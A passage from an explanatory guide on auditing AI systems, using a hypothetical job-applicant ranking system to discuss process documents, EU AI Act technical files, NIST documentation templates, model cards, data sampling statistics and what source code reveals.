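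Even 60 perfect entries would show only that someone recorded a review each time, not that the recruiter read the application or could have spotted a bad ranking. That is presumably why the ICO wants plans and reports for tests of human review. For example, the employer could place 20 strong applications among those ranked low and count how many the recruiters identify. If they identify only two, the control gives applicants little protection even though it operates as written.

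### Evidence across the life cycle

Gomez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to internal audit at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models. Internal audit is a function inside the company that reports directly to the board. They propose 13 kinds of evidence across five phases of the life cycle, with an example control test for each.

| Phase | Evidence | Example of a test |
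|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Governance charter and safety framework | Find cases in which the framework stopped or changed a decision |
| | Board and risk committee minutes | Check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| | Statement of acceptable risk | Compare actual releases with the stated limits |
| Data governance | Records of data origin and processing | Trace a worrying output back to its source and check the filters |
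| | Data protection impact assessments | Check that the company handled requests, such as for erasure, on time |
| | Filtering and cleaning logs | Confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content |
| Model development | Weights of unreleased models | Verify that the evaluated model is the deployed one |
| | Change logs | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| | Bias testing reports | Verify that the company dealt with concerns before release |
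| Evaluation before release | Full reports of simulated attacks | Check that repairs address causes and not just single prompts |
| | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Confirm that the testers tried hard to draw the capabilities out |
| Monitoring after release | Activity and security logs | Investigate attacks that the company detected and blocked |
| | Incident reports | Verify that incidents led to changes in the model, controls or policy |

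The tests in the first phase are the most useful for process documents because they check whether a company behaves as its policy predicts. If a safety framework governs releases, it should occasionally have delayed one. If it has never changed a decision, the company may never have come near the framework's limits, or it may be ignoring the framework, and the auditor has to find out which.

The test for minutes also applies to the ranking system. Suppose the February minutes record that version 3.2 shortlists the minority group at a rate seven percentage points below everyone else's, although the criterion allows a gap of only five. The developer releases the version in March, and no later entry mentions the gap. The minutes would be strong evidence against the developer, because it had no reason to invent the problem. Gomez and colleagues specify that the auditor should see such minutes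 unredacted, because an edited set could easily omit the February entry.

The paper proposes the table but does not report a trial of it. Some of the tests are also much harder than they look. Checking the date on a committee's decision takes minutes, but tracing one output of a large model back to particular training data may not be feasible.

### What the management standards require

Several standards specify which process documents organisations should have. ISO/IEC 42001, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission in December 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have its management review the results. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, applies to the certification bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 and covers matters such as auditor competence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate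 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not whether any particular model is accurate or fair.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act either. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as the ranking system, to have a quality management system.

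EN 18286 is now in force as a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested to support EU law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, adds that the Act's other harmonised standards were still in development. The ranking system's developer can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for quality management, but not yet for accuracy or human oversight.

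CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a public draft from October 2025, gives a good idea of what auditors will receive, though the final wording may differ. The provider must describe roles and responsibilities, control versions, and have someone review and approve each document before it is issued. Whoever approves a later change must have the relevant background information. The provider must keep documents about a system for at least the system's lifetime. The documentation of the quality management system must be "written for an audience of auditors" and common to all the provider's systems. An auditor could therefore read all of it without learning anything specific to a particular version of a system, so the draft also requires written evidence and separate documentation for each product.

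Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no time or authority. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is meant to address this. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not apply to the ranking system, but the system's auditor could borrow the idea. If a role description makes one employee responsible for human oversight at 40 employers, the auditor should ask how many hours a week that employee has for it.

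### Procedures that an AI agent wrote

Written process documents may not reflect practice, as a recent case from drug manufacturing illustrates. In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company told them that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records in order to comply with FDA rules. In its warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, the FDA objected that the company had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and compliant. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, an industry article, describes the letter as the agency's first relating to AI.

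The FDA wrote that an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. It did not object to the use of AI itself. Its other findings were about what people in the factory did or failed to do. The quality unit had not ensured that staff established or followed procedures, or that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and the inspectors saw insects and filth in the building.

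The company had also never validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably yields a product of the required quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. An auditor who judged the company only by the documents it had could easily have missed this omission, but comparing those documents with a list of what the law requires makes it obvious.

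Purolea is a single, rather extreme case, and its products were not AI systems. But developers of AI systems have the same tools and, if anything, are more likely to use them for paperwork. A well-written procedure used to be at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the process. Auditors can no longer assume this, so they should ask who approved the document and what that person changed in the draft. If the approver changed nothing, the interviews become more important.

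### Do such audits reward paperwork?

The complaint that audits reward documents applies most to small developers, which may work carefully but write little down. The draft of EN 18286 defines a procedure as a specified way of carrying out an activity, whether or not it is documented. Three engineers who check each other's work every day have a procedure by this definition, so an auditor would be wrong to record "no evidence of review".

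Defenders can answer that an auditor can learn from a missing document even when an existing one proves little. Recruiters at 40 employers are unlikely to follow the same rule if nobody has written it down. Suppose that 90 per cent of developers whose customers review rejections have a written procedure, and so do 60 per cent of other developers. An auditor who starts with even odds that the reviews take place should raise the probability to 60 per cent after finding a procedure, but lower it to 20 per cent after finding none.

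Gomez and colleagues also argue that findings about governance stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour. They expect behavioural findings to go out of date quickly as the model and the methods of attacking it change, while committees and approval rules change slowly. This is plausible, but they present it as a judgement rather than a measurement, and a longer-lasting finding about a committee is useful only if the committee does its job.

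A missing document can be good evidence, but only if careless developers are less likely to have one. If AI tools raise the share of careless developers with a written procedure from 60 to 85 per cent, finding one raises the auditor's estimate that the developer is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent, and finding none lowers it only to 40. Both results become less useful as documents become easier to produce. An auditor with a week to assess the ranking system should probably spend an hour or two on the procedure and most of the remaining time on the recruiters and the rejection emails.

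## What does documentation of models and data show?

An auditor can learn from a written procedure how recruiters are supposed to use the ranking, but not which data was used to develop version 3.2 or how it performed in tests. Developers record this information in documentation about the model and its data. These documents can omit information, contain errors or describe an older version, and an auditor has to check for each problem separately.

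### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Two proposals from 2018 shaped most of today's documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would describe the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, suitable uses and maintainer. Later that year, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limits.

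Mitchell and her co-authors wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor results for a small group. If version 3.2 got 100 more of the 200 minority applications wrong, its accuracy on all 4,000 test applications would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

*MetaGAI* (2026) mentions later variants, including data cards and interactive or machine-readable model cards. Data cards, introduced in 2022, emphasize where data comes from and whom it represents. System cards describe a whole product, including the filters and other components around the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with new models, but the cards follow no common template.

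### The technical file under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 11*, online text as amended in July 2026). The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points.

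| Points | What the file must contain | Example for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions, connected hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use | Version 3.2 replaces 3.1 and runs inside employers' recruitment software |
| 2(a) to (c) | Development steps, components from other companies, design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs, architecture, computing resources | The developer trained the system to predict whom employers would interview |
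| 2(d) | Datasheets on the training data: origin, scope, selection, labelling, cleaning | An account of the 200,000 past applications |
| 2(e) and (f) | An assessment of the human oversight needed, and any changes planned in advance | What recruiters need to see in order to question a rank |
| 2(g) and (h) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, test logs, dated and signed test reports, cybersecurity measures | The report on the 4,000 test applications, with a name and date |
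| 3 and 4 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why the metrics are appropriate | Accuracy for the minority group |
| 5, 6 and 9 | Risk management, changes over the system's lifetime, monitoring after sale | A plan for checking shortlisting rates at employers |
| 7 and 8 | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of the developer's own solutions, and the EU declaration of conformity | EN 18286 for quality management |

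The Annex requires descriptions but sets no minimum performance. A developer that reports very low accuracy for a minority group has still supplied what point 3 requires, and an auditor has to use Article 15 to judge whether that accuracy is acceptable.

Under point 4, a developer that measures accuracy as agreement with employers' past decisions has to explain why that metric is appropriate, even though a system that copied unfair decisions would score well on it. Point 7 requires a list of standards, but no harmonised standard yet covers accuracy or human oversight, so the developer also has to describe its own solutions for both in detail.

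Smaller companies may supply the same elements in simplified form, using a template that the Commission has to create. Notified bodies, the organisations that carry out official conformity assessments, must accept this template. An auditor should therefore expect a shorter file from a start-up, but still check that no elements are missing.

### The NIST templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 300-1 in July 2026 and took comments until September. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers one template for datasets and another for models. Using the templates is voluntary, but NIST intends to submit the finished text to the American committee that takes part in international standard-setting on AI.

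The dataset template has seven fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, composition and provenance, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. The model template has eight, because it replaces composition and provenance with separate fields for design and training. Both templates require only the identifying descriptors, which must let a reader tell whether a given dataset or model is the one described. A model card containing only a name, a version number and a fingerprint of the file could therefore conform to the template.

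Under the draft, "profiles" tighten these rules for particular uses. The default profile for datasets requires information on composition and provenance. The default profile for models only recommends test results, so a developer could conform to it without reporting any. When a developer says its documentation conforms to the NIST templates, an auditor should ask which profile it used and still read the document.

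Some of the more detailed fields would be very useful in an audit. One identifies the version of the document itself, because a developer may correct a card without changing the model. Another, which the draft only recommends, records who checked the document's accuracy and when. Amironesei and Dunietz also expect internal documentation to be more thorough than public documentation, so an auditor has good reason to request the internal version.

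The draft excludes whole systems. It counts only the architecture and parameters as the model, so the templates would leave out the ranking system's cut-off, the recruiter's screen and any timer that sends rejections automatically. Any of these could matter more to an applicant than the parameters. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, has objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. The group also pointed to existing research on how to document systems.

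NIST considers that work less mature and, according to the draft, has found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. That is a fair reason for a standards body to wait, but an auditor can't wait and should use Annex IV, which covers the whole system, to find out what a NIST-style card omits.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

If the developer had built version 3.2 on another company's general-purpose language model, much of what the auditor wants to know would be in that company's files. Companies that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to documenting each model when they place it on the market and updating the documentation afterwards. They also commit to keeping earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release and protecting the information from unintended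 alterations.

The code's *Model Documentation Form* covers the model's identity, architecture, size, distribution, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For each item, it specifies whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. These companies get the least information, with the number of parameters given only as a range and the origin of the data only as ticked categories, such as web crawling or user data. The authorities can request a description of measures against bias in the training data, but it is not intended for the companies.

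The ranking system's developer would therefore probably have nothing on this point to show an auditor. It could ask the model's provider for more information if it needed it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The form has no field for test results. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm, however, have further documentation duties under a separate chapter.

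### A datasheet and a model card for the ranking system

The ranking system's developer might provide a datasheet with these entries. The last column shows what an auditor can check from the document alone.

| Datasheet field | Entry | Checkable from the document alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Applications dataset, version 5, with a file fingerprint | No, the auditor needs the file |
| Origin | 200,000 applications from 12 employers, 2019 to 2024 | No, the auditor has to ask the employers |
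| Selection | Employers supplied all applications, not only those that led to interviews | No, the auditor has to ask the employers |
| Contents | 60,000 applicants interviewed, 140,000 not | Only that the figures add up to 200,000 |
| Cleaning | The developer deleted names and photographs | No, the auditor needs the data |
| Known limits | Few applications for nursing jobs | Yes, that the developer knew and disclosed this |

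The model card for version 3.2 is just as short.

| Model card field | Entry | Checkable from the document alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 3.2, released on 2 March, with a file fingerprint | No, the auditor needs records from the running system |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for office jobs | Yes, as a statement of what the developer intends |
| Training data | Applications dataset, version 5 | No, the auditor needs records of the training |
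| Test data | 4,000 applications, none of them in the training data | No, the auditor has to compare the two datasets |
| Accuracy | Agreed with the employer's decision on 3,440 of 4,000 applications (86 per cent) | Only the percentage |
| Groups | Shortlisted 52 of 200 minority applicants (26 per cent) and 1,140 of 3,800 others (30 per cent) | Only the percentages and the gap of four points |
| Oversight | A recruiter reviews every application below the cut-off | No, the auditor needs the employers' records |

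The auditor can fully verify only two entries, and both are about what the developer disclosed or intended. The auditor can check the arithmetic in the figures but not the counts used to calculate them.

### Is the document complete?

To test completeness, the auditor compares the document with a template and looks for missing or empty fields. The result depends on the template. Both documents would satisfy NIST's compulsory field. Under Annex IV, however, there would be two gaps, because the model card does not explain why agreement with employers' past decisions is a good measure of accuracy, and there is no signed test report. The datasheet would also be incomplete under Gebru's template, which includes a question about who maintains the data.

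The auditor then has to read the entries themselves. "Various European employers" fills the origin field but would not help anyone decide whether the applications resemble those that version 3.2 now ranks.

### Is it accurate?

The auditor tests the document's accuracy by comparing it with the data or model it describes. Depending on access, the auditor might count the applications from the minority group, search the training data for the 4,000 test applications, or run version 3.2 on those test applications again. Even a small sample of the data can expose some errors, such as names that the developer claimed to have deleted.

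Comparing documents with each other takes less work and is a sensible first step. The model card gives a gap of four percentage points between the groups. If the February minutes give a gap of seven, either one figure is wrong or the developer changed the test, the version or the cut-off in between. Only the card's figure meets the criterion, so the auditor should ask for the system's output on each of the 4,000 applications and recalculate the gap.

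### Does it describe the version in use?

A complete and accurate model card is of little use if it describes a model that employers stopped using in April. The auditor can compare the identifiers in the card with those in the run records, which the system writes each time it ranks applicants. A version number is weak evidence because an engineer may forget to change it. A hash, or fingerprint, is stronger evidence because it is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does.

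In *AI Auditing*, a checklist commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell (2023) asks inspectors to look for a version number, a creation date, a digital signature over the whole software package, a version history, and the parameters used to train each recorded version. With these, an auditor can work out what changed between versions 3.1 and 3.2, for example, and whether an old test result could still apply.

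The documentation must also match the rest of the deployed system. Zhao and colleagues require matching identifiers for the model, the tools it can use and each control around it to support the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented". The same applies to the ranking system. Suppose the model's fingerprint is the same from March to June, but the run records show that the developer raised the cut-off on 14 April. Employers are still using the documented model, but the shortlisting rates in the card are out of date because fewer applicants now get through.

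### How complete is published documentation?

Researchers can measure the completeness of published documentation without access to the underlying data. The largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covered 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. All had more than 100 downloads. The researchers used a software tool to extract information from each model's pages into a standard list of fields, then counted the filled fields.

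The tool found a licence for 73 per cent of the models, dataset names for 39 per cent, technical limitations for 17 per cent and safety risks for 10 per cent. Almost every model had an entry in the description field, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.2 per cent, contained more than placeholder text, so an auditor who checked only whether the field was filled in would have passed nearly all the models.

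Some of the figures probably reflect the tool more than the documentation. The tool found no performance metrics for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found them in over 90 per cent of 100 Hugging Face model cards. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain this gap. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear, and this could also have lowered the other percentages.

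The gaps tend to concern the same topics, such as interpretability and fairness. In the *Atlas* sample, only about 20 per cent of cards covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the way a model reaches its output. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 AI ethics guidelines with documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten actual model cards. It found that developers emphasised capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness. The sample of cards was small, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. An auditor of the ranking system should therefore be prepared for a model card that gives overall accuracy but omits results for the minority group.

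Large companies vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a good test score comes from questions the model has already seen.

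Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates the decline in openness. The team scored several companies for the first time and changed the indicators, making several of them harder to satisfy. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. The scores also partly measure effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better.

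A published result may lack the details needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19 organisations. Of these, 202 were missing at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum output length. Outside parties had reported 186 of the 213 results, so they also leave out these details, not just developers.

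These studies measure whether information is present, not whether it is true or describes the current version. They also cover only published material, while an auditor may see internal files, so a developer whose public card has little detail could still have an excellent technical file.

### The developer as author

Documentation is good evidence of what a developer knew and stated on a particular date. If a model card from March limits version 3.2 to office jobs, and in May the developer sells that version to a hospital for recruiting nurses, the developer can hardly argue that it was unaware of the limit. The card also gives the auditor specific claims to test. Galdon Clavell treats it as an initial picture of the system, which the auditor uses to decide what to investigate and to ask how the developer arrived at its statements.

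Developers write their own documentation and benefit if it makes a good impression. Invented figures are probably the smaller worry, since an auditor who reruns the test could expose them. A developer can more safely pick a flattering measure of fairness or describe a weakness too vaguely to be held to it, and every sentence in the model or data card could still be true. Like written procedures, complete cards are also losing value as evidence of care, because systems can now generate them. *MetaGAI* is a benchmark for such systems.

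As with the February minutes, the auditor can usually accept statements that go against the developer's interest, such as the shortage of nursing applications. The developer benefits from reporting 86 per cent accuracy and a gap below five points, so the auditor should recalculate those figures first.

Earlier versions of the documents can also show what a developer would prefer not to mention. Suppose the card for version 3.1 reported poor accuracy for applicants over 50, and the card for version 3.2 does not mention that group. The developer may have fixed the problem or only deleted the sentence. The auditor can find out by testing version 3.2 on applicants over 50.

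## What can an auditor learn from a sample of the data?

An auditor needs the data itself to check most entries in the ranking system's datasheet. Some checks can cover all 200,000 applications, because a program can count empty fields or search for leftover names within minutes. An auditor needs a sample when a person has to do the checking, for instance by comparing a recorded decision with the employer's own files, or when the developer will not hand over the whole dataset.

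### Which data for which claim

The developer holds training data, test data and data from live use, which in this case is the applications that employers have run through version 3.2 since March. Each type can support or contradict different claims. In the table, "label" means the answer the system learns to predict, which here is whether the employer interviewed the applicant.

| Claim | Data to sample | What the auditor does |
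|---|---|---|
| The data comes from the stated sources | Training data | Compares employers and dates in the records with the datasheet, and asks employers to confirm some of them |
| Applicants consented, or the developer had another legal ground | Training data | Picks applications and asks the employers what they told those applicants about reuse |
| The labels are correct | Training and test data | Compares recorded decisions with the employers' files |
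| The data is representative | All three | Compares the mix of jobs, ages and groups in training and testing with the mix in live use |
| No test application was in the training data | Test data | Searches all the training data for each sampled application |
| Applications have not changed since training (no drift) | Live data from several months | Compares recent applications with the training data |

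The records alone rarely show whether people consented to the use of their data, since an application does not normally state what the applicant agreed to. The sample only gives the auditor specific cases to ask about. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that querying the model cannot establish consent either.

Sampling both datasets is a poor way to find leakage, the overlap between training and test data. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 test applications are also in the training data. An auditor who draws 300 test applications and 2,000 training applications has only about a 7 per cent chance of drawing both copies of at least one duplicated application. An auditor who instead searches the whole training set for the same 300 test applications would almost certainly find several. The auditor does not need to read the training data for this, only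 to be able to find out whether a given record is in it, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. The search should include near matches, since the same person may have sent slightly different applications to two employers.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative". Shen and colleagues say an auditor needs either all the data or a sufficiently large random sample to judge this. They also warn against inferring too much from the result, because a model trained on skewed data can still treat groups equally if the developer gave more weight to under-represented people during training. A model can also treat groups unequally even though its data was representative.

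### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can generalise from the sample to the whole dataset. But the sample will contain few records from small groups. If the minority group makes up 5 per cent of the training data, as it does of the test data, a random sample of 299 applications will contain about 15 from that group.

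A stratified sample solves this by drawing separately from each group, for example 299 applications from the minority and 299 from everyone else. Suppose the auditor finds six wrong labels among the minority applications and none among the others. The error rate in the minority sample is 2 per cent. Because the minority makes up only a twentieth of the data, the correct estimate for the whole dataset is 0.1 per cent, not the 1 per cent that pooling the two samples would give. An audit report should give the rates for both groups, because the overall figure would hide the minority's higher error rate.

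To stratify this way, the auditor has to know who belongs to the minority group, which is sensitive information. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of data quality under EU law, cites Article 10(5) of the AI Act as allowing developers to process such information in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Galdon Clavell proposes that inspectors ask whether the developer separates and de-identifies information it needs to check a model but not to train it.

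For a targeted sample, the auditor picks records where faults are most likely, such as applications from an employer that changed its software halfway through, or those for which version 3.2's output differs sharply from the recorded decision. This finds more faults per hour than random sampling, but the share of faults in a targeted sample is a poor estimate of the share in the dataset. An auditor with time for both should draw the random sample first and use the results to choose the targets.

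### The chance of finding a fault

Let p be the share of faulty records. A single random draw misses the faults with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Records drawn | 5 per cent faulty | 1 per cent faulty | 0.1 per cent faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
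| 2,995 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

So the 60 rejection emails the auditor sampled to test human review were enough to catch a failure affecting one case in 20, but would probably have missed one affecting one case in 1,000. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. To look for a fault affecting 1 per cent of applications, an auditor needs 299 records whether there are 200,000 applications or 200 million.

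If all 299 records are clean, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the applications are faulty, because a higher rate would produce at least one fault in at least 95 of 100 such samples. In general, n clean records put the upper limit at roughly 3/n. Nearly 2,000 of the 200,000 applications could still be faulty, so the developer can't cite the clean sample as proof that its data contains no errors. If the auditor finds three faults instead, the best estimate is 1 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 per cent.

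The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a fault on seeing it. If the auditor notices only half of the wrong labels, the chance of catching a fault that affects 1 per cent of records with a sample of 299 falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

It also assumes that the records were chosen at random. If the developer chose them, the auditor can't use the sample to put a limit on the fault rate, because a developer whose data was 20 per cent faulty would still have 160,000 clean applications to choose from. The selection can be biased without any dishonesty, since an engineer asked for "a few hundred typical applications" will naturally leave out the odd ones. Such a sample still shows the auditor what the records look like, which fields they contain, and some of the faults in the data if any appear in the sample.

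The auditor should ask the developer for the fingerprint of the dataset file before picking the record numbers, so that the developer can't alter the selected records unnoticed. If the developer can't produce some of those records, the auditor should count them as unresolved and not accept substitutes.

Even a properly random sample covers only what is in the file. According to the datasheet, employers supplied all their applications, including those that did not lead to interviews. To check this, the auditor has to start outside the dataset, for instance by picking 100 rejected applicants from one employer's records and looking for them in the training data. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed all its training data unless the person checking knows what to look for, which the auditor can learn here from the employer's records.

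### What inspection has found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a program to flag labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, then showed flagged items to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

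In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, people rejected the labels of 2,916 of the 5,440 images that the program had flagged. That is 54 per cent of the flagged images, but about 6 per cent of the 50,000 images in the validation set. The 6 per cent is a minimum, because nobody checked the other images.

The errors did not change how models ranked on the existing test sets. However, larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so with somewhat more errors, the worse model would have ranked higher. The ranking system's 86 per cent accuracy has the same weakness, because it depends on whether an employer recorded 4,000 decisions correctly.

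Accurate labels can also measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health care costs as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. But the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

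An auditor who compared a sample of the recorded costs with the hospitals' bills could have found every one correct. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which the program did not predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has auditors of medical systems check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. For the ranking system, the proxy is the employer's decision to interview. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to rate 300 past applications without seeing the decisions, then check whether employers interviewed minority applicants less often than others with the same rating.

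A more recent inspection also concerns job applications. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned web images, which developers use to train AI models. According to its datasheet, it is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and its download software blurs faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random subset of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 per cent, to find out what the collection contained. They searched the subset for words such as "resume".

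The search led to 3,634 images that the researchers could download. They inspected these and kept 805 that showed legible, apparently real résumés or cover letters, and matched 168 of those to people with a public online presence. From this they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. Some of the documents they inspected disclosed a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. They also estimated that the blurring tool had missed faces in at least 100 million images.

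The datasheet's warning was correct, but a reader could not have learned from the datasheet how much personal data the collection contained or how often the blurring failed. Because the sample was random, the researchers could scale up their counts. The keyword search made the work manageable, but it would have missed many résumés in other languages, so the result was a minimum. By April 2025, more than a fifth of the links in the subset no longer worked, so the researchers saw a somewhat different dataset from the one that earlier users had downloaded.

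### The BSI's catalogue of data criteria

The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published a draft catalogue called QUAIDAL in July 2025 to make the AI Act's data requirements concrete. Silicon Saxony's *Methodological guidelines on data quality in AI systems presented* (2025), which carries the announcement, describes it as a modular guide mainly for providers of high-risk systems, who can use it to select suitable measures early in development and then check that they have carried them out.

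QUAIDAL has four levels, much like the VCIO model. It breaks ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, into building blocks, then into practical measures, and then into 143 metrics and methods. heise online's *Data quality* reports that, for representativeness, QUAIDAL calls for recording as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weighting subgroups deliberately and including enough data on rare combinations. For the ranking system, that could mean checking whether the training data contains enough applicants who are both over 50 and from the minority group, not just enough from each group separately.

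ETSI, a European telecommunications standards organisation, has published 18 data-quality metrics with formulas. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* summarises them. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence - Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a planned European standard, prEN 18284, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

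As with the VCIO grades, someone still has to decide which result is good enough, and many metrics have to be compared with information from outside the dataset. If 2 per cent of the training applications are for nursing jobs, that is a serious gap for a system that a hospital uses but fine for one that ranks office workers.

### Reading other people's applications

Privacy is a developer's strongest reason to refuse a sample. Applicants sent their details to an employer to get a job, not to have an auditor read them years later. Résumés can also include other people's details, and some that Hong and colleagues examined contained referees' contact details or the birth dates of applicants' children.

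An auditor who can explain why 299 records are enough does not need to copy 200,000. Galdon Clavell suggests planning for sampling by asking whether the developer has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits and has weighed the risk to the people in it. The sample must be random to support a limit on the fault rate.

The auditor can also inspect the records at the developer's premises and take notes on faults but no copies. This protects applicants fairly well and lets the auditor see complete records, but makes it harder for a second auditor to check the work later.

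Redacting a sample allows it to be taken off site, but can remove the evidence. If the developer blacks out names before handing over the sample, the auditor can no longer tell whether the developer deleted them before training, as the datasheet claims. It is better for the auditor to look at the original records on site and take away a redacted copy. Hong and colleagues had to keep the images to study them, so they stored them on a secure server. They also reworded the examples they published so that nobody could find the originals by searching for the text.

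A third possibility is for the developer to run queries while the auditor watches. The auditor writes the query, such as a count of interviewed applicants by age group, and receives only the totals. This works well for checking representativeness and leakage, but a total can't show whether a particular label is wrong. Very small totals can also identify people, so the developer may have to withhold them. The auditor also has to confirm that the query runs on the right file, by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one in the datasheet and including a question whose answer is already known, such as how many applications one employer supplied.

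## What do source code, scripts and configuration files add?

A sample of the data shows an auditor what the developer collected, but not what the developer's programs did to it before training. The ranking system's datasheet lists only one cleaning step, the deletion of names and photographs. Suppose the developer also runs a script (a short program) before training that removes every application with a gap in employment. The 200,000 applications in the dataset include people with gaps, so a sample of them would look normal. The auditor would most likely discover the unlisted step by reading the code.

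### What the developer can hand over

Source code is the program text that people write. Configuration files hold the settings a program reads when it runs, such as the ranking system's cut-off. Auditors can use each of these artefacts to settle a different kind of claim.

| Artefact | Claim it can settle | Example for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Data-preparation scripts | Which records and fields the developer removes or changes before training | Whether the script deletes names |
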